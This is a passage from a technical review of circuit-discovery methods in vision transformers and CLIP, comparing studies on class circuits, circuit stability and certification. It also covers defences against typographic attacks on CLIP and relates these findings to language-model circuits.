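A milder bias would go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the full model gives a zebra photograph 12 points for "zebra" and 7 for "horse", and gives a horse photograph 8 for "zebra" and 11 for "horse". A circuit that has lost some inhibition might add 4 points to "zebra" on every image. It would still classify the zebra photograph correctly, by 16 to 7, so accuracy on zebras would stay perfect, but it would also label the horse photograph "zebra", by 12 to 11. A search that uses only the target logit could easily produce such a circuit, because an edge that lowers "zebra" on horses may also lower it a little on zebras.

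Vi-CD's circuits must carry evidence from the animal to score as high as they do. Every deleted edge takes its value from the inpainted scene, so a circuit with no edges gives the model's output for an empty savannah. If that output were usually "zebra", small random circuits would also score well, and they don't. Vi-CD's circuits might still carry only the evidence that the scene contains something striped or four-legged, combined with a bias towards "zebra".

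The obvious way to test the zebra circuit is to run it on images of horses, okapis and fences, each with its own inpainted scene, and count how often it answers "zebra". Andrade and Konkle do this for AlexNet when they correct for false alarms. Żukowska and colleagues report no such count for single-class circuits.

Circuits in language models often fail tests of this kind. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with that from removing another task's. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, the difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. These circuits were important but hardly task-specific. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but the neurons varied more from one example to the next.

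Vi-CD's nodes are also heads and MLP blocks, so the same problem could affect its circuits. Selecting edges might make the circuits more specific, since two classes can use the same head through different connections. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, circuits for unrelated tasks shared at least a quarter of their nodes, measured by Jaccard similarity, but often only 5% to 15% of their edges.

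### Circuits for related classes

Żukowska and colleagues compared OpenCLIP's class circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their edges. The circuit for the Pembroke corgi shared more edges with the Cardigan corgi's than with those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to the circuits for rifles and assault rifles, and had little in common with those for animals. The same pattern appeared in each class's core, the edges found in every repeated search. Dog breeds shared many more core edges with one another than with unrelated classes.

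This is good evidence that the choice of edges depends on the class and isn't just noise. If every circuit were the same general-purpose pathway for objects, the revolver circuit would resemble the corgi circuit as much as the rifle circuit. Backgrounds are also unlikely to explain the pattern, since each photograph and its inpainted version share the same background.

However, overlap doesn't show whether one circuit could perform another's task. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for naming categories and the circuit for matching capitals to countries on each other's tasks. The two had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped. Similarly, a Pembroke circuit might recognise Cardigans or label them all Pembrokes, and the Jaccard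 similarity would be the same either way.

### Joining two class circuits

Two further experiments come closer to testing for false alarms. Żukowska and colleagues took OpenCLIP's circuits for the ten Imagenette classes and kept those with more than 80% accuracy. For each pair of classes, such as church and golf ball, they made eight combined circuits, each containing every edge from one church circuit and one golf ball circuit. They tested the combined circuits on images of both classes, with random circuits of similar size for comparison. They report that the combined circuits can distinguish the two classes without further training.

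A union that predicted "church" for every image would be right on only half of a balanced set, so this test penalises a one-sided bias. The task is also harder than choosing between two labels, because OpenCLIP compares each image with all 1,000 class names. The result is evidence that the edges carry information about which object is present.

The union test doesn't show that either circuit can distinguish classes on its own. A union can have almost twice as many edges as either part, and the golf ball edges may supply the inhibition that the church circuit lacks. The test also contains only churches and golf balls, so a union could label every castle a church and every egg a golf ball and still get a perfect score. Imagenette's classes are also easy to tell apart. A union of the Pembroke and Cardigan circuits would be a much stricter test, and Żukowska and colleagues had already found circuits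 for both breeds.

In the other experiment, they searched for two-class circuits directly. They ran Vi-CD with a threshold of 0.0004 on images split evenly between two classes, and repeated the search eight times for each pair. Then they checked whether each edge in the resulting circuits had appeared in a circuit for the first class, the second class, both or neither. For every pair, the largest group was the edges that had appeared in circuits for both classes.

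They conclude that the model reuses the single-class pathways to tell two classes apart. Some of the overlap arises because they pooled the edges from all of a class's repeated searches. An edge that turned up in one church circuit and one golf ball circuit therefore counts as shared, even if most circuits for either class lack it.

If most of the edges really are shared, that fits poorly with another of their conclusions, that the model organises its computation into separable mechanisms. An edge in the reduced graph carries a vector of 768 numbers at every patch position, so the same edge can transmit evidence of a church in one photograph and of a golf ball in another. Much of the difference between the two classes would then lie in what the edges carry rather than in which edges the circuits include. Running each church circuit alone on the golf ball photographs would help to settle this.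 If it usually classified them as golf balls, it would be a general pathway for recognising objects. If it usually classified them as churches, its high accuracy on churches would partly reflect a bias towards that label.

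## Circuits for misleading text in CLIP

Circuits for processing text are easier to compare across studies than class circuits, because each study of class circuits uses its own classes and tests. Several groups have looked for the part of CLIP that processes words in images, and all of them tested it by disabling it and checking whether CLIP went back to classifying the image by its object instead of the misleading text.

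### When a word overrides the object

In a typographic attack, someone adds a written word to an image and CLIP classifies the image by that word instead of by the object shown. Rajaram and colleagues give the example of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" taped to it, which CLIP may classify as an iPod. The weakness probably comes from CLIP's training on captioned images, because the words on a shop sign or a label often appear in the caption too.

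Some words mislead CLIP much more often than others. Żukowska and colleagues tried 29 words on OpenCLIP. Writing one large "orange" on each image made "orange" the top answer for 56.5% of images, but "projectile" was never the top answer. They kept 13 effective words for their experiments.

A test of a text circuit needs three numbers: accuracy on attacked images, accuracy on ordinary images, and the attack success rate, which is how often the model names the written word. A low success rate means little alone, because a badly damaged model that answers at random would also almost never name the written word.

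### Traffic lights with the wrong label

Rajaram and colleagues used CLIP to classify traffic lights as red or green. The attacked images included text naming the opposite colour. The team also wrote "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" on unrelated ImageNet photographs, in random sizes, colours and places. These photographs contain the text without a traffic light, so researchers can use them to find a circuit for the text alone.

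Cross-Layer Attribution looks for channels that influence one another across layers. It was run on 50 images and found a text circuit. Disabling this circuit raised accuracy on attacked images from 3% to 87%. The paper describes the change as pruning 6% of the edges in layer 3, one of the network's main stages.

Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, so a score of 3% means that CLIP almost always followed the text. Breaking its ability to read would alone have raised accuracy to about 50%. The further 37-point gain shows that CLIP could still detect the colour of the light.

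The experiment is weaker evidence about the circuit's connections. The published procedure sets the circuit's channels to zero in each layer and restores every other channel to its original value. In the circuit's last layer, this overwrites any effect of the earlier zeros. Setting only the circuit's channels in that layer to zero would give the same result, so the test can't show that the earlier channels belong in the circuit.

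Rajaram and colleagues tried three stages of the network and a range of circuit sizes but don't say whether they chose the best combination using separate images. They call the intervention minimally destructive but report no accuracy on ordinary traffic lights and no comparison with random channels in CLIP.

### Subtracting the text signal along edges

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD, their edge-by-edge search, to find text circuits in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. The clean input is a photograph with misleading text added, because the behaviour to explain is naming the written word. The corrupted input is the same photograph without the text. The object appears in both, so the search tends to drop edges that carry only information about the object.

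They then weakened the text signal in the circuit instead of deleting the edges. For each sender and each patch position, they scaled the activations with and without text to length 1, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over 160 pairs of images. The result is a direction v that points from "no text" towards "text". When the model runs on a new image, they change the sender's output h to

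$$h' = h-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2+\varepsilon}\right)v$$

where α sets the strength and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 0.5). The fraction is 8, so a strength of 0.4 subtracts (0, 1.6) and leaves (3, 2.4). A strength of 1 would remove the text component completely. If h pointed away from v, the ReLU would make the correction zero.

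They tested three layouts: one large word, many small words, and words along the border. The figures are averages over the attack words.

| Accuracy or attack success (%) | Large text | Small text | Border text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, before → after | 57.0 → 55.8 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 57.1 → 49.9 |
| Attacked images, before → after | 34.7 → 50.0 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 |
| Attack success, before → after | 39.1 → 2.8 | 39.4 → 1.6 | 39.5 → 3.1 |

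The fall in attack success partly reflects the choice to report each result at the steering strength that cuts attack success by 90%. The effects on accuracy are more informative. For large text, steering lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.2 points and restored 69% of the object-recognition accuracy lost to the attack. For border text, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 7.2 points and restored 47%.

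The rates before steering are also oddly similar across the three layouts. When Żukowska and colleagues measured the attacks separately, the word "church" succeeded on 48.5% of images as large text, 74.9% as small text and 75.4% along the border. In the steering experiment, its starting rates were 46.5%, 46.9% and 48.3%, all close to the earlier rate for large text. The other words show the same pattern. Perhaps the team tested all three circuits on images with large text, and the columns differ only in the images used to find the circuit. In that case, the last column would show that a circuit found with border text also works against large text, but not that it works against border text.

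The controls are better here than in the traffic-light experiment. Steering the same number of edges from outside the circuit didn't reduce attack success until the model's accuracy had dropped badly, and strong steering up to the middle layers sometimes made the attack more successful. Steering random edges, which can include some from the circuit, gave a weaker and less consistent reduction. These results are good evidence that the circuit's edges carry more of the text signal than other edges do.

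### Weapons in captions

Żukowska and colleagues also steered OpenCLIP on *RoCOCO*, a benchmark from Park, Um and colleagues (2023). Its "Danger" test changes one word of a caption, for example giving a woman by a tram a red gun instead of a red umbrella, and adds the false caption to the pool the model has to pick from. The test adds no writing to the images. To make the false captions hard to reject, Park and colleagues replaced words whose removal barely changes the model's representation of the caption.

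The text circuits don't help here, so Żukowska and colleagues used their class circuits for assault rifles, revolvers and rifles to subtract the weapon signal from the model's processing of the image. The error score is the share of images with a false danger caption among the top results, and it started at 11.68%.

| Error score at strength 0.4 (%) | Assault rifle | Revolver | Rifle |
|---|---|---|---|
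| Steering the circuit's edges | 5.15 | 5.69 | 4.86 |
| Steering as many random edges | 9.09 | 9.23 | 8.79 |

The model also picked the right caption slightly more often, 42.0% to 43.5% of the time compared with 40.4% before.

Steering random edges achieved about 41% of the circuits' reduction. This is probably because the control uses the same steering procedure, so it also subtracts a weapon direction, just in other places. The choice of edges clearly matters, but much of the effect doesn't depend on it.

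Żukowska and colleagues attribute the improvement to steering removing traces of danger from the representations of harmless images. A simpler explanation is that steering pushes every image away from every caption that mentions a gun. That would lower the error score even if the representations contained no such traces, and it would also make the model worse at describing photographs of real guns. They report no test on such photographs. It would also be useful to compare steering with subtracting a weapon direction once from the final image representation. If this worked as well, the defence would not need the circuit.

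### Dyslexify and the heads that look at text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, searched for whole attention heads instead of edges. To find where the written word reaches the class token, they first trained two linear classifiers at each layer of five OpenCLIP models, one to predict the word from the class token's state and another to predict the object. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose sharply to over 99% by the last layer. Attention layers generally raised both accuracies and MLP blocks lowered them, so the search covered only heads.

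Next they scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text:

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here A is the attention that the class token pays to patch t of image x in head h, and the sum in the denominator runs over all patches. If a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the class token itself, 0.6 on the text and 0.2 on other patches, that image adds 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 to the head's score. They used 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre.

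A head that always attends to the bottom of the image would also get a high score, so the ranking alone isn't evidence that a head responds to text. To guard against this, Hufe and colleagues disable one head at a time, starting with the highest score, and keep it in the circuit only if accuracy improves on attacked images, where the text is in random places. They stop before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point, or after rejecting ten heads in a row.

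The circuits contain 8 of the 144 attention heads in ViT-B, 29 of 288 in ViT-L and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG, the largest model. Disabling a head means setting what it writes to the class token to zero and leaving its output at the patches unchanged.

Disabling the text heads raised ViT-B's accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images from 46.9% to 66.8%, and on ordinary ones from 74.4% to 75.0%. Accuracy also improved on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes, which were not used to choose the heads. On one such set, Disentangling, ViT-B improved by 31 points to 85%. The method also helped a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. Misleading text had lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling the text heads raised it to 81.4%.

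Besides switching the circuit's heads off, Hufe and colleagues varied how much those heads attend to the class token instead of the patches. The more attention they moved to the class token, the weaker the attack became, and moving it back to the patches made the attack stronger. The top-ranked head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, seems to shift its attention in a similar way without intervention. It attends more to patches when an image contains text, including watermarks already in ordinary ImageNet photographs.

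The model also became much worse at reading, as expected if these heads carry information about text. ViT-B's accuracy on a word-recognition test with a short list of candidate words fell from 55.5% to 25.0%.

Hufe and colleagues found the high-scoring heads only in the second half of the network, while Żukowska and colleagues weakened the attack by steering only edges into early layers. Both findings can be right, because early layers may process letter shapes at the patches, where a classifier trained on the class token can't detect them, and later heads may then copy the result to the class token.

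### A successful defence can use too many heads or too few

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, define a text circuit as the smallest set of components whose removal keeps errors low on both attacked and ordinary images. None of these studies shows that its circuit is the smallest, and Liu, Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a working circuit can be much larger than the smallest one.

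They score a head by the information it copies as well as where it looks. For a random direction in the head's output, they calculate

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

where s_j is the attention score of patch j before the head turns scores into weights, A_j is the resulting weight, V_j is how strongly the patch's content points in that direction, and F is the weighted average over all positions. The value is positive if looking more at patch j would strengthen the signal. A head counts as a text head if these positive values are concentrated on patches with writing, averaged over many random directions.

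In ViT-H, they tried three cut-offs on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attacked images. Accuracy was 53.4% without intervention. It rose to 75.9% with 24 heads disabled, 76.3% with 15 and 66.5% with four. Dyslexify reached 68.3% on the same benchmark with 24 heads, so disabling four heads achieved most of Dyslexify's gain.

The two methods must use at least some different heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues search only the last fifth of the layers, which excludes Dyslexify's top-ranked head in ViT-B. Yet on RTA-100, ViT-B reached 68.7% with their heads and 68.3% with Dyslexify's. Apparently the text's influence on the output can be interrupted in more than one place, so a successful defence doesn't identify a unique circuit.

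The circuits aren't complete either. Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with software that detects text in an image and blurs it. Blurring raised ViT-B's accuracy on attacked images to 68.5%, and Dyslexify achieved about 92% of that gain. For ViT-G, blurring reached 79.6% and Dyslexify 68.8%, or about 67% of the gain. Blurring is an imperfect comparison because it can miss text or cover part of the object, but the 11-point gap suggests that a lot of text information still reaches ViT-G's output with 29 heads disabled. The reading test also suggests that some text information remains. ViT-B was still right 25% of the time on the short lists, which contain 50 words, while guessing would be right 2% of the time.

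Some of the text can bypass the class token, because many systems that answer questions about images pass every patch to a language model. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) completely disabled text heads in the image encoders of three such systems. On Gemma 3, this raised accuracy under attack by about one percentage point, but disabling the same number of random heads worked just as well except on the hardest questions. Disabling text heads had no clear effect on InternVL3.5.

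### How good a random set can be

The same November paper includes the most thorough random control for text heads in CLIP. For each of five CLIP models, Liu, Ye and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as their selected set, and disabled them in the same way.

| Change in accuracy on attacked images (points) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-g | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
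| Selected heads | +18.6 | +14.6 | +23.3 | +18.5 | +12.8 |
| Random heads, average | −5.1 | −0.8 | +7.9 | +4.8 | −3.7 |
| Random heads, best of 20 | +11.8 | +11.7 | +16.5 | +16.4 | +12.6 |

The selected heads outperformed the random sets every time, but in ViT-bigG the best random set came within 0.2 points. On average, random sets reduced performance on ordinary images by 4 to 12 points, compared with at most 3.3 for the selected heads. Because a single random set could look useless or nearly as good as a real circuit, a control based on a few draws, such as the three runs in the RoCOCO experiment, gives only a rough idea of how well random sets can perform.

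Liu, Ye and colleagues also checked whether text heads respond specifically to words. Replacing the words with scrambled letter shapes gave almost the same ranking of heads in ViT-B, so the heads seem to detect writing whether or not it is readable. Images with a blank or solid border instead of text worked about as well as real text for predicting which ViT-B heads were worth disabling, so some of these "text heads" may attend to borders. In ViT-H, shapes other than writing were much less predictive.

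### Edges or heads

Żukowska and colleagues cite Dyslexify but don't compare their edge circuits with it. The published numbers give edges no obvious advantage.

| Study | What it changes | Attacked images (%) | Ordinary images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues, CLIP | Channels | 3 → 87 | Not reported |
| Żukowska and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | Edges, by steering | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
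| Hufe and colleagues, ViT-B | 8 heads | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 |

Dyslexify restored 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack in ViT-B, and edge steering restored 69% for large text. This gap is too small to rank the methods, because the experiments used different images and attack words, and edge steering was tested with 1,000 possible labels while Dyslexify was tested with 100.

The steering may not have acted on individual edges. Żukowska and colleagues write that they intervene only on circuit edges, but also that they change the sender's output at the location of each edge. If they changed the output itself, the change would reach every later component that reads from that sender, including those outside the circuit. The experiment would then be closer to steering a set of heads and MLP blocks.

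A direct comparison would use one model and one set of attacked images. Researchers could subtract the same text directions first from Dyslexify's eight heads as a whole, then only along the circuit's edges, adjusting the strength until both methods reduced accuracy on ordinary images by the same amount. If subtracting along the edges protected the model better, or preserved more of its ability to read, that would be evidence that the connections matter as well as the components they join.

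## Whether the same circuit is found twice

A search run on 128 photographs of zebras may return a different circuit when run on another 128. If the two circuits have little in common, at least part of each reflects the choice of photographs rather than the network. Żukowska and colleagues measured how much the circuits found by Vi-CD, their edge-by-edge search, vary in this way. Anani and colleagues developed a procedure that discards the parts of a circuit that vary.

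### Twenty searches for one class

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times for each class, each time on a different sample of 128 photographs. They compared the circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Circuits for the same class scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Two circuits of 200 edges with a similarity of 0.6 share 150 edges, and each has 50 that the other lacks. At a similarity of 0.8, they share about 178. Two random circuits of that size in the reduced graph of 2,041 edges would share about 20, for a similarity of 0.05.

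The average similarity between circuits rose each time the number of photographs used in the searches doubled, from 8 up to 128. This suggests that much of the variation comes from which photographs happened to be chosen, and that samples larger than 128 might reduce it further.

Edges from attention heads to later attention inputs and MLP blocks varied most. In both ViT-B and OpenCLIP, most of these edges appeared in fewer than half of the runs for a class.

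### A third of which edges?

Żukowska and colleagues also report that 34.5% of "all edges" appear in at least 90% of the runs for the same class. If this means all 2,041 edges in the graph, about 704 edges are stable, and the average circuit must contain at least 31% of the graph's edges. That can't be true of ViT-B, whose circuits contain less than 10%. Either OpenCLIP's circuits are much larger, or the 34.5% is a share of only the edges that at least one run selected.

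The second explanation is more likely, because Vi-CD also did well with very small circuits on OpenCLIP. This explanation also fits the other results. For example, if 120 edges appeared in every zebra run and 230 others each appeared in 35% of runs, the average circuit would have about 200 edges, and two circuits would have a similarity of about 0.59. The stable edges would be 34% of the 350 edges ever selected and about 6% of the graph.

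The same ambiguity affects the result for attention heads. About 92% of the edges in the reduced graph start at heads, and a small circuit has to leave out most of them. If the analysis includes edges that no run selects, it counts these consistent rejections as instability, and heads would look unreliable simply because they have so many edges. If it includes only edges that at least one run selects, the choice of heads really is the least repeatable part of the circuit.

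### Keeping what nearly every search selects

*Certified Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, turns repeated searches into a rule for choosing a circuit. The procedure deletes each photograph in the dataset with probability p_del, runs a circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times with new random deletions. For each component v, it estimates

$$p_v(D)=\Pr\big[\text{the search selects } v \text{ after random deletions from } D\big]$$

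If p_v is above a threshold τ, the component joins the circuit. If 1 − p_v is above τ, the procedure certifies that the component is outside the circuit. Otherwise it abstains, which also leaves the component out. With τ at 0.95 and the confidence level at 99.9%, a component has to appear in about 970 of the 1,000 runs to join.

The theorem concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph. With confidence of at least 1 − α, every certified component keeps its status on any dataset within a radius of

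$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

edits. For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, the ratio is 5.67, so r is 5.

The formula comes from the chance that the random deletions remove every replaced photograph. If someone replaces five photographs, the deletions remove all five replacements with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the search is then unaffected. The replacements can therefore change the outcome in at most 41% of runs, so a component that appeared in 95% of runs before would still appear in at least 54%. With six replacements, the minimum would be 48%, which is no longer a majority.

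(The printed theorem covers only datasets fewer than r edits away, but the argument also works for exactly r edits.)

However, 54% is well below the 95% threshold. The theorem states that a certified component would be certified again on the edited dataset, but the proof shows only that it would still win a majority of runs. So after five replacements, the procedure might abstain on a component it had certified, or certify one it had left out.

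A higher deletion rate increases the radius but leaves the search with fewer photographs. For most of the image experiments, Anani and colleagues used 50 photographs per class and a deletion rate of 0.6, so each run had about 20 photographs and the radius was only 1. With 50 photographs, raising the radius to 11 or 59 noticeably reduced the circuits' accuracy, because the deletions left at most about three photographs per run. With 1,000 photographs, circuits with a radius of 59 outperformed ordinary circuits on every test set.

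Even 59 edits change less than 6% of a dataset of 1,000. Vi-CD's repeat runs used a new sample each time, which is a much larger change than any of these guarantees cover.

### Certified neurons in ResNets and ViT-B/16

The certified circuits for images consist of neurons, not edges. In the ResNets, a neuron is one of 3,840 channels at the outputs of four blocks. The circuit includes every connection between the selected channels, so the procedure doesn't test which connections matter.

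The underlying search ranks the channels in each layer and keeps the top share. Anani and colleagues tried three rankings: by relevance to the class, by average activation, and by each channel's activation rank on each image. They found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on ImageNet and four other datasets. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, OOD-CV contains objects in unfamiliar settings, ImageNet-C contains blurred images, and ImageNet-O contains objects that don't belong to any ImageNet class.

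The table gives the highest accuracy for ResNet-101 and, in brackets, the share of channels kept. Each arrow points from the ordinary circuit to the certified one.

| Accuracy (share kept), % | Full network | Relevance | Activation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 (70) → 95 (34) | 80 (70) → 82 (50) | 81 (70) → 82 (59) |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 (40) → 94 (34) | 20 (40) → 36 (33) | 24 (60) → 28 (59) |
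| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 (40) → 93 (27) | 36 (40) → 54 (27) | 44 (40) → 46 (39) |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 (70) → 92 (42) | 66 (70) → 71 (50) | 67 (70) → 69 (59) |
| ImageNet-O | 81 | 93 (70) → 98 (42) | 87 (70) → 90 (49) | 88 (70) → 89 (58) |

Certification helps most when the search ranks channels by relevance, and adds only one to four points when it uses activation rank. Certified circuits also have better accuracy curves on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 the highest accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differ by at most about two points. For ViT-B/16, certification helps most on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, where certified circuits are also substantially smaller.

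The figures are best cases, because each one uses the circuit size that worked best on that test set. The ImageNet test also reuses the photographs from the search. The ImageNet-O results are hard to interpret, because any ImageNet label for those objects must be wrong.

Anani and colleagues also built circuits from channels that appeared in more than half of the 1,000 runs. These circuits did better than ordinary ones but much worse than certified ones, so the certified circuits' gains come from requiring near-unanimity as well as from averaging many searches.

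### Stable circuits can still be biased

The relevance circuits are suspiciously accurate. The certified circuits score between 92% and 98% on all five test sets, while the full network's accuracy ranges from 7% to 81%. As in the other tests that use images from a single class, a circuit that labeled every image as that class would also score well on all five.

In the February 2026 preprint, Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on ImageNet photographs of other classes. The full network classified 83% of these correctly, ordinary relevance circuits 67%, and certified circuits 1%. The researchers interpret this drop as evidence that certified circuits are specific to their class. But a zebra circuit that labelled every photograph "zebra" would also misclassify nearly all of these photographs. Counting false alarms, as Andrade and Konkle did, would distinguish between the two explanations.

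The activation circuits show less sign of this bias. Like the full network, they are much less accurate on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. In the preprint, they still correctly classified 65% of other classes' photographs. They also keep more of the network on ImageNet and gain less from certification.

Certification can't detect this kind of bias because it measures only whether the search makes the same choices. A search that ignored the photographs and always returned the same channels would be certified.

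Anani and colleagues tested repeatability by running the whole procedure 40 times with the same photographs, changing only the random deletions. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.973. This shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a consistent vote, but it isn't comparable to Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8, which was measured on new samples.

They searched again on each of the four other image sets, which came closer to Vi-CD's test. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet counterparts than ordinary circuits did. On ImageNet-O, the overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds of circuit.

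### What certifying edges would cost

Storing each photograph's relevance scores and reusing them in every run makes it much faster to repeat a search 1,000 times. For ResNet-101, this cut the time per class from about 1,007 seconds with a straightforward implementation to 2.4 seconds. A single ordinary circuit took about one second.

The same approach can certify edges if the search scores them separately for each input. Anani and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small with EAP-IG. On name completion and the date task, certified circuits reached full accuracy with a tenth to a half of the edges that EAP-IG needed. On a harder version of name completion, with distracting questions and answers inserted, the certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary EAP-IG circuits. The radii ranged from 8 to 59.

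Vi-CD can't reuse scores this way because each edge's effect depends on which edges have already been deleted, so it would have to run the whole search 1,000 times. With a deletion rate of 0.6, a dataset of 128 photographs and a processor that handles 1,000 images per second, this would take about 29 hours per class on the reduced graph.

### Circuits in language models also vary

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from language models. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, which should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and changed the prompts in three ways: resampling the original dataset with replacement (bootstrap resampling), generating a new dataset, and paraphrasing the prompts.

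| Average Jaccard similarity | All models and tasks | GPT-2 Small, name completion |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Fresh dataset | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Paraphrasing changes circuits least in these averages, although Anani and colleagues cite this work as evidence that it can change them markedly. The effect also depends on the model. On the date task, paraphrasing gave a similarity of 0.64 for the base Llama model and 0.85 for the version trained to follow instructions.

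The comparison between bootstrap resampling and the other two changes may not be fair. In the base Llama model, name-completion circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts after bootstrap resampling, but on only 15% with fresh datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the original datasets may also have differed.

Vi-CD's repeat runs are most like the fresh-dataset test, and their similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 is in the same range as the language-model results. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Vi-CD hasn't been tested in exactly that way, but its similarity on new samples would mostly be too low to meet that threshold.

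Circuit size also affects these scores. Many of the circuits from Méloux and colleagues have fewer than 30 edges. If two seven-edge circuits share five edges, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.56. The measure also counts every edge equally, whether it has a tiny effect or the whole answer depends on it.

Some of the variation remains even when effects are measured exactly. On GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of removing each edge on individual prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the average effect, and with EAP's estimates it was often larger than the average. If exact effects varied as much in a vision transformer, averaging over eight photographs would leave an uncertainty of about 18% of the effect, and averaging over 128 would leave about 4%. Most edges would then be clearly above or below the threshold, but those close to it could still be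 included with one sample and excluded with another.

### A noisy search or several routes to one answer

Żukowska and colleagues give two explanations for the differences between Vi-CD's circuits. In the discussion, they attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, which may have several partly overlapping routes to the same answer. In the appendix, they point to randomness in the search, where small differences in early choices can lead to larger ones later.

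The two explanations can work together. If Vi-CD tests edges in a fixed order, as ACDC does, it should always delete the first of two interchangeable stripe heads, so redundancy alone wouldn't make the circuit vary. But if the heads aren't quite interchangeable, the first head's effect might fall just below the threshold in one sample and just above it in another, and every later test would then start from a different circuit.

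The network may also use different routes for different photographs. It might recognize a close-up by the animal's stripes and a distant shot by its outline, so a sample with more close-ups would give a different circuit. To check this, researchers could group the photographs by distance or pose and compare the circuits within and between groups.

The language-model results may include an example of several routes. When Méloux and colleagues changed the settings of EAP-IG on the instruction-trained Llama, one date-task circuit had 10 edges and another had 28. The two shared only three edges, yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts. But most of the other settings also gave an error of 20%, so this measure may hardly depend on which edges the circuit contains. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits are consistent with there being several valid explanations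 but don't prove it.

Larger samples would reduce the noise, but a search with a fixed order could still return the same circuit every time only because it always deletes the same one of two good routes. Reversing the order on the same photographs would be more informative, because sampling couldn't explain any difference between the two circuits.

Another test would corrupt the edges that differ between circuits. Suppose two zebra circuits share a core, and each has 50 edges that the other lacks. Researchers could corrupt each set of 50 separately in the full network, then both sets together. If the two sets are alternative routes, corrupting either one should do little harm, but corrupting both should lower accuracy, unless a third route takes over. If the extra edges are noise, corrupting all 100 should make little difference.

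Running the core alone on new photographs would be a simpler first step. If the core recognised zebras as well as the complete circuits did, the varying edges would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the circuit would need at least some of them, even though no particular ones appear every time.

If Vi-CD chose one stripe head in half of its runs and the other in the rest, neither would reach the 95% needed for certification. The certified circuit would then contain neither head and might no longer recognise zebras. The ResNet experiments don't rule this out, because their rankings score each channel separately and can keep two channels that do the same job.

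## How visual circuits compare with language-model circuits

The smallest edge circuits reported for language models contain about 0.03% of the network's edges. Vi-CD's circuits in ViT-B contain just under 10%, which makes them look hundreds of times less compact. Much of that gap comes from how the studies count edges, and the rest is hard to interpret because the studies test their circuits differently.

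### Sizes reported for language models

Conmy and colleagues report that researchers had already found by hand all 68 edges in ACDC's circuit for completing a span of years. This is good evidence that the search didn't pick up irrelevant edges, but it doesn't measure how well the circuit works alone. For that, Hanna and colleagues set a target of recovering at least 85% of GPT-2 Small's performance with 1–2% of its edges, or about 325 to 650.

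On the name-completion task, Bhaskar and colleagues found that an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges matched GPT-2 Small as closely as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. They also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 Small, on the task of deciding whether expressions such as "(not False) and True" are true. They found one circuit for prompts that only give instructions and another for prompts that include three worked examples.

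| CodeLlama-13B | Edges | Accuracy with instructions (%) | Accuracy with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

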